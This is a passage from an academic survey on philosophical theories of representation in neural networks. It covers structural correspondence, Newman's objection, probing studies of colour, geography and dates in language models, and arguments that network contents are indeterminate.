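Suppose three vehicles, *a*, *b* and *c*, lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 along a line in activation space, and a red, a blue and a green cup are at positions 0, 1 and 3 along a line on a table. Of the six ways to assign the cups to the vehicles, only one preserves all the distances. The vehicles furthest apart, *a* and *c*, must stand for the cups furthest apart, red and green, so *b* stands for the blue cup. Since *a* is closer to *b* than *c* is, it must stand for the red cup, which is closer to the blue cup than the green one is.

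If *c* and the green cup move to position 2, the distances become 1, 1 and 2. The middle vehicle must still stand for the blue cup, but *a* could stand for red and *c* for green, or the other way round, because both assignments preserve every distance.

This happens whenever an arrangement has a symmetry, meaning a way of rearranging its members that preserves all the relevant relations. If one assignment preserves the relations, then following it with a symmetry gives another that does too, so structure fixes content only up to symmetry. Requiring an isomorphism leaves one assignment for the points 0, 1 and 3, two for 0, 1 and 2, six for the corners of an equilateral triangle and eight for the corners of a square.

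Two cups have only one distance between them, and swapping the cups doesn't change it. A code that preserved only distances therefore couldn't distinguish "red is left of blue" from the swapped scene. A code that also preserved order would distinguish them, although we could still reinterpret it by switching which cup is which and reading *left of* as *right of*.

A correlation can remove the ambiguity if it involves the right vehicle. In the case of 0, 1 and 2, evidence that *a* responds to the red cup rules out the reversed assignment, but evidence that *b* responds to the blue cup does not. Distances alone would also leave eight ways to match place cells to locations in a square arena. Tying one cell to a corner reduces these to two, and tying another to a place off the diagonal through that corner leaves one. Shea's account of place cells combines both sources of content. A cell's responses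 as the rat moves around determine which place it stands for, and the exploited match determines what co-activation represents.

Near-symmetries are also a problem, because real systems match the world only approximately. If both the vehicles and the cups were at 0, 1 and 2.1, the reversed assignment would get two of the distances wrong, but only by 0.1. In a noisy system, that difference may be too small to rule out the reversed assignment.

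### Newman's objection and the appeal to exploitation

So far we have treated the relations as fixed and asked which vehicle stands for which thing. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman showed that a structural match means little if we may choose the relations freely. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's view that perception gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. Newman objected that if we say only that some relation with a given structure holds among a set of things, we say almost nothing about them beyond how many there are.

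If a structural match were enough for content, almost anything would represent almost everything. We can assign any three neurons to three cups at random, one to each, and rank one neuron above another if its cup costs more. This ranking matches the order of the cups' prices perfectly, because we defined it that way. We could do the same with the cups' ages or weights, and with pebbles instead of neurons. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already had a structural correspondence to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country.

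The usual reply is that only relations the system exploits count. Shea says a match is exploitable if later processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the relation in the world matters for the system's tasks. The system exploits the match if the match helps to explain how the system performs those tasks. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls don't meet the first condition for being exploitable. We can define a relation among the calls for eagles, leopards and snakes that matches how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't compare one call with another.

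Cummins's example of a toy car shows how the same structure can be exploited in one system but not in another. A pin moves along a slot in a card as the car's wheels turn, and bends in the slot steer the car around a track. If someone starts the car at the right place, it can get round without detecting where it is, because distances along the card correspond to distances along the track. If a sensor instead constantly detected the car's location and moved the pin to the matching point on the same card, the car would no longer rely on distances along the card.

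The two-unit layer that compares the positions of a red and a blue cup doesn't exploit a match between vectors either. The difference between its vectors (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.5) matches the difference between two scenes, but the network produces these vectors on different occasions and never compares them. Shea draws a similar conclusion about the honeybee's dance. The dance varies systematically with the direction of nectar, but the bees that watch it don't use relations between dances.

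Exploitation also helps to choose between similar contents. In a 2016 experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, people learned to adjust silhouettes of birds that varied in neck and leg length. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched how much the birds differed in both lengths, and partly matched how much they differed in leg length alone. Shea asks which match would most improve performance if it became more exact and most harm it if it became less exact. A closer match to both lengths would help people more than a closer match to leg length alone, so difference in both lengths is the better candidate for the content. The test can still leave several candidates, such as slightly different scales for measuring distance.

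The reply to Newman is a problem for anyone who hoped to explain content without appealing to history. Shea's account of tasks relies on the processes that stabilised a system's behaviour, such as evolution and learning, or on a designer's intentions, so it needs some of the same facts as theories based on training history. Cummins's theory doesn't need those facts to assign content, but that makes it more vulnerable to Newman's objection.

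Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, hold that exploitation is not enough for representation, and that a mechanism must also be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking whether several sources agree. Their formal definition of a match, adapted from work on information flow by Barwise and Jerry Seligman, allows matches that hold for only some of the items involved. Such matches are easy to find, so whether a mechanism represents something depends mostly on whether it can check its information. By this standard, a cups network with a single camera would not represent the cups, since it has nothing to check the camera's readings against. That seems too strict for explaining how simple systems succeed, but it does give a clear sense in which a system could treat one of its own states as mistaken.

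### Comparing different networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied structural ideas to neural networks in his state-space semantics. On this view, a concept corresponds to a point or region of activation space, and its content depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. Two people, or two networks, have similar concepts if those concepts occupy similar positions in their respective spaces.

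In a 1992 book, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked how anyone could compare positions in different spaces. If each axis is the activity of a particular unit, a network with three units in a layer and a network with forty have no axes in common. If we instead identify axes by what they represent, such as brightness, we need to know already that an axis in one network has the same content as an axis in the other, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

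Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell responded in 2000 with a measure that doesn't require matching axes. They gave two networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. Suppose a layer with one unit responds to three inputs with 0, 1 and 3, while a layer with two units responds with (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 4.8). The distances are 1, 2 and 3 in the first layer and 2, 4 and 6 in the second. The two lists are perfectly correlated, although the layers differ in size and scale. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, using different input encodings and numbers of hidden units. The networks generally developed very similar patterns of distances, and Churchland cited this work as an answer to the challenge.

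The measure shows that we can compare the spaces, but it doesn't rely on structure alone. It pairs the vectors that each input produces in the two networks, so the inputs determine which points correspond. It also doesn't show what the vectors represent, since two networks could share a structure that matches many things in the world equally well.

Researchers now use similar measures to compare large models, but some of the similarity they find may be due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues discussed in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, proves that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the previously reported similarities disappeared, leaving more modest, local ones.

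Fodor and Lepore's *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) argues that similarity of content wouldn't be enough even if we could measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A theory that assigned the sentence a content merely similar to its actual one could therefore get its truth conditions wrong. Similarity also fails to explain behaviour that depends on small differences. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, but an animal's survival can depend on telling them apart.

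The cups layer is an example of the problem. Its vector is (0, 0.01) when red is a centimetre to the left of blue, and (0.01, 0) when blue is a centimetre to the left of red. These vectors are only about 0.014 apart, although "red is left of blue" is true in the first case and false in the second. When red is 90 centimetres to the left, the vector is (0, 0.9), which is 0.89 away from (0, 0.01), yet the sentence is true in both cases.

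This is a good objection to identifying sameness of content with closeness, but a structural theorist doesn't have to identify the two. A match can assign an exact gap to each vector, and a gap of one centimetre in one direction is not the same as a gap of one centimetre in the other. The theorist then has to explain what picks out this match, and similarity doesn't explain it. In his encyclopedia article on connectionism, James Garson thinks Laakso and Cottrell's work offers hope of comparing concepts across individuals, but finds it unclear whether similarity can fix what words refer to, as a standard theory of meaning requires. He adds that most connectionists who favour similarity reject some of the assumptions behind that requirement.

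### Colours, places and dates in language models

A model that receives only text might still have internal states whose relations match something outside text. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. They used CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They placed each colour word at the average position of the colour samples that people had given that name. They compared the similarities among 18 common colour words in CIELAB with those among the words' vectors in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

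The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. When they put the colour words into otherwise identical sentences, such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer reached 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. A value of 0.24 means that the two spaces agreed about which of two pairs of colours is more alike in roughly 62 percent of comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the colours' positions, the correlations were no longer significant.

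The match is therefore real but weak. It also largely doesn't depend on a language model, since simpler fastText vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, reached 0.23. The agreement seemed to come from broad clusters, such as violet with purple and lavender, rather than from a consistent ordering of colours within them.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On names they had not seen, probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York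 City. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had "basic ingredients of a world model".

A probe trained to predict countries' coordinates from a model's internal states can succeed even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country and nothing else about location. The probe can learn to output Japan's latitude when the Japan feature is active and Brazil's when the Brazil feature is. The resulting map looks good, but the probe learned the arrangement of the countries from the coordinates in its training data, not from the model.

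To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from a given country and then tested them on that country. For each place tested, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the true location than the tested place itself. Chance would give an average of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence that the model itself encoded location, and noted that features for regions other than countries could produce the same result.

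Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the main tests with vectors that record only which words tend to occur together. GloVe has one fixed vector per word, so Barenholtz represented a name by averaging the vectors of its words. Wikipedia2Vec has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people that share a name have separate vectors. The table compares both sets of vectors with the smallest Llama-2 model on the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

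| Vectors | *R*² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | *R*² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed word associations therefore account for much of what the probes recover, although the comparison somewhat favours Wikipedia2Vec because it starts with the right article, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to.

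High scores also require little detailed geography. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century of someone's death gives a score that rounds to 1.00. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz excluded whole continents from training, predictions for an excluded continent were worse than guessing its average coordinates, whichever vectors the probe used.

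But the language model's activations did contain some information about location within countries. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear method could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its predictions correlated with positions within countries at about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. However, this finer information contributes little to the original probes' high scores. These results are about models from 2023 and earlier, and newer ones may have more detailed maps. Even a more detailed match would not show whether a model represents places or the ways people write about them.

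*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word statistics can produce such maps. It derives the geometry for simple word vectors and finds that the predictions carry over to larger models. For example, historical time forms an open curve and cyclic time forms a circle. Circles bring back the problem of symmetry, because if the twelve months were evenly spaced around one, distance alone would allow 24 ways to match the points to the months. Any point could be January, and the months could run in either direction. Something else, such as December's association with Christmas, would have to determine which point stands for which month.

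### What a text-only model would have to exploit

Structural correspondence offers a reply to the octopus argument, which holds that a system that has only encountered text cannot represent coconuts. The reply is that a system's internal structure can match things the system has had no contact with. Williams thinks this reply could work but that finding a match isn't enough. The vectors for colour words might match the colours only because they match patterns in how people use the words, and those patterns match the colours. If the model succeeds by exploiting the match with word use, the match with the colours is a side effect.

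One of Williams's two questions about exploitation is whether the relations among a model's vectors affect its later processing. Experiments by Merullo and colleagues suggest that some do. They extracted a vector that a model adds when it answers a question about Poland's capital with "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" or "Somalia" pushed it towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but the successes suggest that the model can use a consistent offset between countries and capitals. Evidence that a model uses one kind of relation doesn't show that it uses others, so distances between colour words would need separate tests.

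The other part is whether the model succeeds because its internal relations match the world, which depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't yet heard and kept writing "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would be wrong for a model whose task is to state the capital, but right for one whose task is to predict the next word. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams argues that training determines the task, and that truth can become part of that task when people rate a model's answers.

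A model trained only to predict text might still exploit a match with the world as a step towards its predictions. To write in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce errors. But it could also rely directly on which country and city names occur together. Williams proposes to test which it does by changing the model's activation space. The real capitals and the word statistics differ in places, since "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. Researchers could shift the vectors to match one or the other more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean more accurate word predictions for a model trained only on text, and more correct answers for one trained on human ratings.

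In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read locations from two models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the models' activations towards or away from those the probes associated with a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped slightly. This is evidence that the models use whatever the probes detect. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't compare these effects with the effects of changing how well the activations match word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only from text. Barenholtz's results make the missing comparison more important, because they show how closely word associations can follow geography.

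### Whether analogue representation is already structural

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory identifies attention heads as parts of a transformer that could exploit relations between vectors. An attention head calculates the dot product of two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The total affects how much information one word's position receives from another's. Mallory says that older recurrent networks, by contrast, compress the preceding text into a single vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

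Mallory uses this difference to distinguish analogue from structural representation. The heights of a thermometer's column are analogue representations because their structure mirrors that of the temperatures. They would be structural representations only if some operation used the relations between them, as in a device that subtracted yesterday's height from today's to find the change in temperature.

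Corey Maley rejects the distinction in a 2026 paper. On The Brains Blog, he says his thesis is that "structural representation" and "analog representation" are two names for one kind. Maley also argues that theorists should define their terms by homomorphism rather than isomorphism. Mallory accepts this second point, since there is no reason to forbid two vehicles for the same thing, but keeps the distinction. A medium can vary in ways that no operation uses, and adding dimensions of variation doesn't add operations that use them.

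The dispute is partly about words, but the difference Mallory describes is important for testing networks. If a model's vectors for dates lie in order along a line, they have an analogue structure. The reply to Newman requires that the model exploit that structure, and finding that it compares two dates by using their positions on the line would be evidence that it does.

### Whether sentences are structural representations too

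Shea doubts that joining a subject to a predicate is a form of structural representation. If it is, sentence-like vehicles are a special case of the structural view, not a rival to it. On a map, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns. In "the cup is red", the corresponding relation is the joining of "the cup" to "is red", and the obvious candidate for what it represents is instantiation, the relation between a thing and a property it has. But this leads to Bradley's regress. The cup, the colour red and the relation of instantiation could all exist without the cup being red, so we seem to need a further relation to connect them, and then another to connect that one.

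In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that a theory of representation doesn't have to solve this problem. "The cup is red" is true if and only if the cup is red, however things come to have their properties, and the same pattern holds for other subjects and predicates. They also note that on some definitions, the relation between the parts of a structural representation only has to mirror a relation in the world, not represent it.

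This seems a fair answer to the regress. But defenders of the language of thought also accept the pattern of truth conditions, so the pattern doesn't show that the match explains how sentences get their content. To show that, one would have to apply the test used for place cells and ask whether the system succeeds because it exploits a match between joined symbols and the properties of things.

Shea's other argument is that predication is far more general than other structural representation. Once the closeness of contour lines on a map stands for the steepness of a slope, it can't also stand for something unrelated. Joining a subject to a predicate leaves open which property the predicate stands for. Heemskerk and Piccinini agree that there is a difference but think it is one of degree. Even some spatial relations are less restrictive than others. Almost anything can be above something else,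 but a solid object can't have just anything inside it.

In the cup example, this difference in generality would affect which contents a system can easily add. A map that uses distance to represent distance can show that the red cup is 50 centimetres from the blue one, but it needs a new convention to show that the red cup is older. A system with subjects and predicates needs only a symbol for "older than", which it can combine with the symbols it already has for the cups.

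## The case that network contents are indeterminate

Information, training history and shared structure each rule out some candidate contents for an internal state. Defenders of indeterminacy reply that several candidates always remain, and that no further fact determines which is correct. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether a vector represents cups or cup-shaped patches in an image, however much we learn about the network.

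### Four kinds of rival content

The best-known case comes from a 1959 study of frogs by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues. Some cells in the frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and their signals help the frog catch insects. Piccinini (2022) points out in *Situated Neural Representations* that even theorists who largely agree about what determines content disagree about what these signals mean. Some say "fly", others "something small, dark and moving", and others "food".

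On one account of the frog's history, the signal is supposed to indicate flies, because flies feed the frog. In the comments on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of this kind, Kenneth Aizawa objects that another account is just as natural. On that account, the frog gets its flies by representing moving black dots, because snapping at such dots often yields a fly. The two accounts do not differ on what happened to frogs and flies.

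The same problem arises for a network. Suppose a camera films a red cup and a blue cup, and one unit in the network is active when the red cup is to the left of the blue cup. The obvious content is that the red cup is to the left of the blue cup, and the table lists one rival of each kind.

| Kind of rival | Candidate content | When it differs from "the red cup is left of the blue cup" |
|---|---|---|
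| Disjunctive | The red cup or a red bowl is left of the blue cup | Only a red bowl is on the left |
| Nearer along the causal chain | A red patch is left of a blue patch in the camera's image | Someone holds an old photograph of the cups in front of the camera |
| Permuted reference | The kettle stands in relation L* to the lamp | Never |
| Decoder-relative | The radio is on | The radio is off while the red cup is on the left |

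Suppose a unit that seems to represent another kind of object also responds to a red bowl. Either the unit is wrong, or its content is disjunctive and covers bowls too, in which case the apparent mistake is a correct response. Training favours the first description if it penalised responses to bowls, but if no bowl appeared in training, the network's record fits both.

The unit correlates with every stage in the causal chain between the cups and itself, including the light, the pixel values and the activations of earlier layers, so each stage is a rival candidate for what the unit represents. Neuroscientists usually name the far end of such a chain, as when they say a cell represents an edge or a face. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that this way of talking gives them a convenient justification for concentrating on distant causes and ignoring the intermediate ones. A sceptic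 can add that choosing "edge" over "pattern of light" then reflects neuroscientists' interests.

Piccinini answers that the stages behave differently when an animal moves. Suppose the camera moves to half its original distance from the cups. The gap between them in the image doubles, but the gap on the table stays the same. If an internal state also stays the same, it matches the gap on the table better than the gap in the image. This is good evidence where a network must handle changes of viewpoint, though a sceptic could still propose that the state's content is a long disjunction of image patterns. A network that only receives pictures from one fixed camera provides no such evidence.

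The idea of permuted reference goes back to W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist hearing the unknown word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. It could mean "rabbit", but also "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are present together. Hilary Putnam later gave a general recipe. Let π be any rearrangement of the objects in the world. Reinterpret each name of an object *x* as a name of π(*x*), and each relation R as a relation R* such that:

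R*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) if and only if R(*x*, *y*)

Permuting reference leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged in every possible world. If π exchanges the red cup with the kettle and the blue cup with the lamp, then L* holds between the kettle and the lamp exactly when the red cup is left of the blue one. The permuted content and the original are therefore correct in the same worlds, and no experiment could distinguish them. If contents are sets of possible worlds, the two are the same content. Permuted reference is thus a problem only for someone who attributes contents finer than sets of worlds, whereas the other three rivals differ in when they count the unit as correct.

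Decoder-relative rival interpretations arise because a code has meaning only under a convention for reading it. The bits 01000001, for example, can stand for the number 65 or the letter A. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) gives the example of a string of bits that one program reads as an image and another as sound. An activation vector considered alone is just as open to different readings, but the network's later layers process it in one particular way. If the vector makes a robot arm reach for the red cup, reading it as "the radio is on" does not help explain why the arm finds the cup.

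### Egan's view that content is a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan took part in the same blog discussion. She argued that the natural relations to which theories of content appeal connect a mental state with cows, but equally with cow stages and undetached cow parts, and that minor tweaks won't solve the problem. Egan doesn't want scientists to stop talking about content. She thinks that such talk is a *gloss*, which helps readers to see what a theory is about but does none of the explaining. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

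1. Content is explanatory only if it belongs to the "theory proper", the part of a theory that is enough to explain an ability.
2. To belong there, content must meet two conditions. Scientists must use it to classify internal states, in such a way that a change of content would change the system itself. And a natural relation must determine it.
3. Scientists actually classify states by the mathematical functions they compute.
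4. Scientists' practical purposes help to determine which contents they attribute, and the problem of rival contents gives some reason to doubt that any single natural relation could do so instead.
5. So content is not explanatory.

The two-unit cups layer, which computes max(0, *r* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *r*) from the cups' positions, shows the appeal of this view. If someone feeds it the prices of two products instead, (0, 0.5) will correlate with a difference in price, although nothing inside the layer has changed. For Egan, the theory proper contains the function, the steps that compute it, and the facts about what the activations normally correlate with. Similarly, a neuroscientist could say that a cell represents "face", "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line". She chooses "face" because her readers want to know about face recognition.

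Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets them. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers. Half of them captured its shape, such as the positions of the hairline and eyes, and half its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that a face cell in effect multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If a face were described by just two numbers, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance, a cell with weights (1, 0) would give 3 and a cell with weights (0, 1) would give 5. Both cells perform the same operation, a dot product, but Chang and Tsao distinguish such cells by whether they encode shape or appearance. Heemskerk takes this to be a classification by content.

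Egan could answer that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines a cell's weights, which make sense only as a record of the features of faces the cell responds to. But Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what correlates with a state, and she could use these to make sense of the weights. The study shows that an explanation of face recognition has to mention features of faces, but it is less clear that the explanation also has to call those features the cells' content.

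Heemskerk also proposes a way to narrow down contents without relying on researchers' purposes, which is to hold that a state can represent only what the system can detect and what later parts of the system can decode. Suppose something is "grue" if it is green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen after 2040. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, a researcher with a calendar could use it to detect grue. But if the neurons that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50, the animal can't use it to tell green from blue, and so can't use it to detect grue. The same distinction matters for Chang and Tsao's results. They showed that researchers can reconstruct any human face from the activity of 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain reads the cells in the same way.

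The test can make contents more precise. If the only unit that reads the cups layer checks whether its second number is positive, that unit can't decode the exact gap between the cups. Heemskerk also accepts some unfamiliar results, for example that "face" is only a gloss on Chang and Tsao's cells, whose real content is a technically defined range of shapes. But the test doesn't settle how far along the causal chain the content lies. A later layer processes the same numbers in the same way whether they carry information about a cup or about a patch in an image.

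### Whether content can be determinate enough

Piccinini thinks it is a mistake to demand a single exact content. The basic states that guide an animal's behaviour need only be determinate enough to do that. If "fly", "small dark moving thing" and "food" apply to the same things where the frog lives, it doesn't matter which we use. In a footnote, Piccinini admits that these terms probably don't apply to the same things, since frogs eat much more than flies, and leaves it to neuroscientists to find the best description.

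On this view, some disjunctive contents are harmless. People used the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, long before chemists could tell them apart, and Piccinini holds that the word means something that can be either. Error is still possible, because an animal can correct itself. If it takes a horse for a cow on a dark night, it will expect mooing, and as it gets closer, what it sees and hears should make it switch to a representation that predicts better.

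This reply works less well for many artificial networks. Piccinini's account of content relies on a body that acts on its surroundings and gets constant feedback from them, and a network that has only classified stored photographs has neither. People also move networks into new settings. In a factory where every red vessel is a cup, "red cup" and "red vessel" apply to the same things, so the indeterminacy makes no practical difference. In a café with red bowls, whether the network makes a mistake can depend on which of the two contents we assign it, and its training didn't settle that choice.

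### Interpreting the whole system at once

Perhaps there seem to be so many rival interpretations because we have been interpreting one state at a time. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and the meanings of his words together. Donald Davidson had called a version of this project *radical interpretation*, although his interpreter starts only from behaviour. Chalmers describes a counterpart for AI systems that starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

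Lewis limited the possible solutions with several constraints. Roughly, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should be those that someone with his history ought to have, and they should make sense of what he does. The meanings we assign to his sentences should fit the beliefs he uses them to express, and should follow from reasonably simple rules. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

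Such constraints exclude some rival interpretations of the cups unit. If the robot arm reaches left whenever the unit is active, and training rewarded it for picking up the red cup, then the belief "the red cup is on the left" makes sense of the movement and "the radio is on" doesn't. But the constraints don't exclude the permuted interpretation, because we can reinterpret the goal in the same way as the belief. The arm is then trying to do something equally strange to the kettle, and the movement makes just as much sense as before.

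Lewis later added a constraint that does exclude it. Other things being equal, we should prefer interpretations that use natural properties and relations, such as *green* and *left of*, over contrived ones like *grue* and L*. In the blog discussion, Dan Ryder gives a similar reply to Egan. He argues that the most natural explanation of why evolution preserved a system for tracking objects mentions objects, not their undetached parts, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons without mentioning undetached parts of protons. On this view, anyone who denies that some explanations are more natural than others has a problem with science in general, not just with mental content.

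This seems a good answer to Quine and Putnam, if we accept that some properties are more natural than others. It helps less with the other rival contents, because a red patch in an image is about as natural to represent as a red cup. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies, while theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Researchers increasingly combine the two approaches.

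### Duede's doubts about deep learning models

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good reason to believe that such models contain fine-grained representations. Duede thinks we lack evidence for any detailed interpretation, and the argument doesn't depend on there being too many possible ones.

Duede distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience, an internal state represents something if it has a suitable effect on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. Duede thinks it trivial that networks have representations in this sense. In the relational sense, a scientific model represents a target by corresponding to it. Such a model is fine-grained if we can say systematically what most of its parts stand for. In a simple regression equation, nearly every variable stands for something measured.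 By contrast, one type of fluid model, which uses a two-dimensional grid and discrete time steps, can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow although much of its structure corresponds to nothing in a real fluid. Duede places deep learning models nearer to the fluid model, since their inputs and outputs stand for features of a target but we can't assume that the units and weights in between do.

One argument for a richer view is that each layer builds complex concepts from simpler ones. Researchers who trained a network to predict a property of chemical compounds reported that its early layers responded to the presence of particular elements and its later layers to interactions between them. Duede replies that combining mathematical functions is not the same as combining meanings. If each layer represents the one before it, the last layer may represent only other layers, just as a photograph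 of a painting of an orchard represents the painting rather than the orchard.

Another argument against fine-grained contents, from Duede, is that networks spread information over many units. If every unit contributes to every content, then adding one training example or repeating the training changes what each unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect a unit to have a settled meaning.

But contents can be stable even if single units are not. Suppose two units output (2, 1) or (5, 4) when the red cup is on the left, depending on the lighting, and (1, 2) or (4, 5) when the blue cup is. No threshold on either unit separates the two arrangements, but the first number minus the second is always 1 for red and −1 for blue. Retraining might change both units but preserve the role of some combination of them. This possibility shows that the search should not be limited to single units, though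 only experiments on trained networks can provide the evidence Duede demands.

Duede's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because "fine-grained" here describes how many parts of a model have a meaning, not how sharply one state's content differs from a rival's. A few of a network's states could represent the arrangement of the cups while thousands of its units have no assignable meaning. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that ordinary deep networks fail the more demanding accounts of scientific representation because their users don't do the interpretive work those accounts require. Less demanding accounts suit networks better but risk making representation trivial. The paper suggests that building a scientific theory into a network's architecture could help.

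### Causal mediators and a different notion of representation

Krakauer and Ramsey think that causal mediators often explain as much as representations do. Sprevak and Fallon report that one of Krakauer and Ramsey's targets is a 2024 approach to testing for neural representations by Pohl and colleagues. In the cups network, the unit turns on when the red cup is on the left, and turning it on makes the arm reach left. A researcher can use these causal facts to predict what will happen if they switch the unit on by hand, without referring to content. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence before anyone calls a state a representation, such as evidence about how higher-level computations use the state.

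A defender of content can reply that the causal story leaves out success and failure. It predicts that the arm will reach left if a photograph fools the camera, but it doesn't classify the movement as a mistake. Krakauer and Ramsey could explain the mistake by adding that training rewarded the arm for grasping the cup. But on a theory like Shea's, a state already has content if it correlates with the cup's position, guides the arm, and persists because of such successes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call this "representation".

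Aizawa defends neural representations in another way, arguing that scientists infer these unseen states because they would best explain behaviour. This defence is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers can read every activation directly and still disagree about what it represents.

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs from that of cognitive scientists and philosophers of science in how it treats content, use and the ability to misrepresent. If they are right, an engineer's statement that a layer "represents" cups is not evidence for or against the layer having content in the philosopher's sense. A network could meet Harding's criteria of information, use and misrepresentation whatever its engineers mean by the word.

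### Measuring ambiguity

Lässig tries to turn the problem of decoder-relative content into something measurable. The motivation comes from consciousness. If brain states alone determine experience, then the state of seeing a red square can't also be the state of seeing a green triangle under another decoder. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy of its possible interpretations I:

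Ambiguity = H(I | R)

This is the uncertainty about the interpretation that remains once we know the representation. It is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten interpretations are equally likely, and zero if only one is possible.

The experiments used small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tested whether their connections alone were enough to identify each one's digit. The method compares the incoming weights of every pair of neurons, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of similarities. It then tries all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and selects the one whose grid best matches an average grid from five networks with known labels. In a separate test, a trained decoder estimated how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, based on the input neurons'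 connections.

| Training of the network | Digits identified by matching grids | Accuracy of distance estimates (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | about 0 |
| Standard | 38% | 0.844 |
| With dropout | 100% | 0.695 |

Guessing would identify 10 percent of the digits. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off some units, here a fifth of those in the hidden layers. It made almost no difference to how well the networks recognised digits, so two networks can perform equally well while one is far more ambiguous by this measure. The perfect score comes from only ten test networks. With just two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because swapping the two neurons doesn't change the similarity between them.

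Lässig scores these results by dividing the remaining uncertainty by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The digits score at least 1 with dropout and 0.122 with standard training. The scores for distance, 0.419 with dropout and 0.654 without, are harder to interpret, since the same formula would give about 1.6 for an *R*² of 0.99. Distance from the centre also doesn't distinguish some positions, because all four corner pixels are equally far away.

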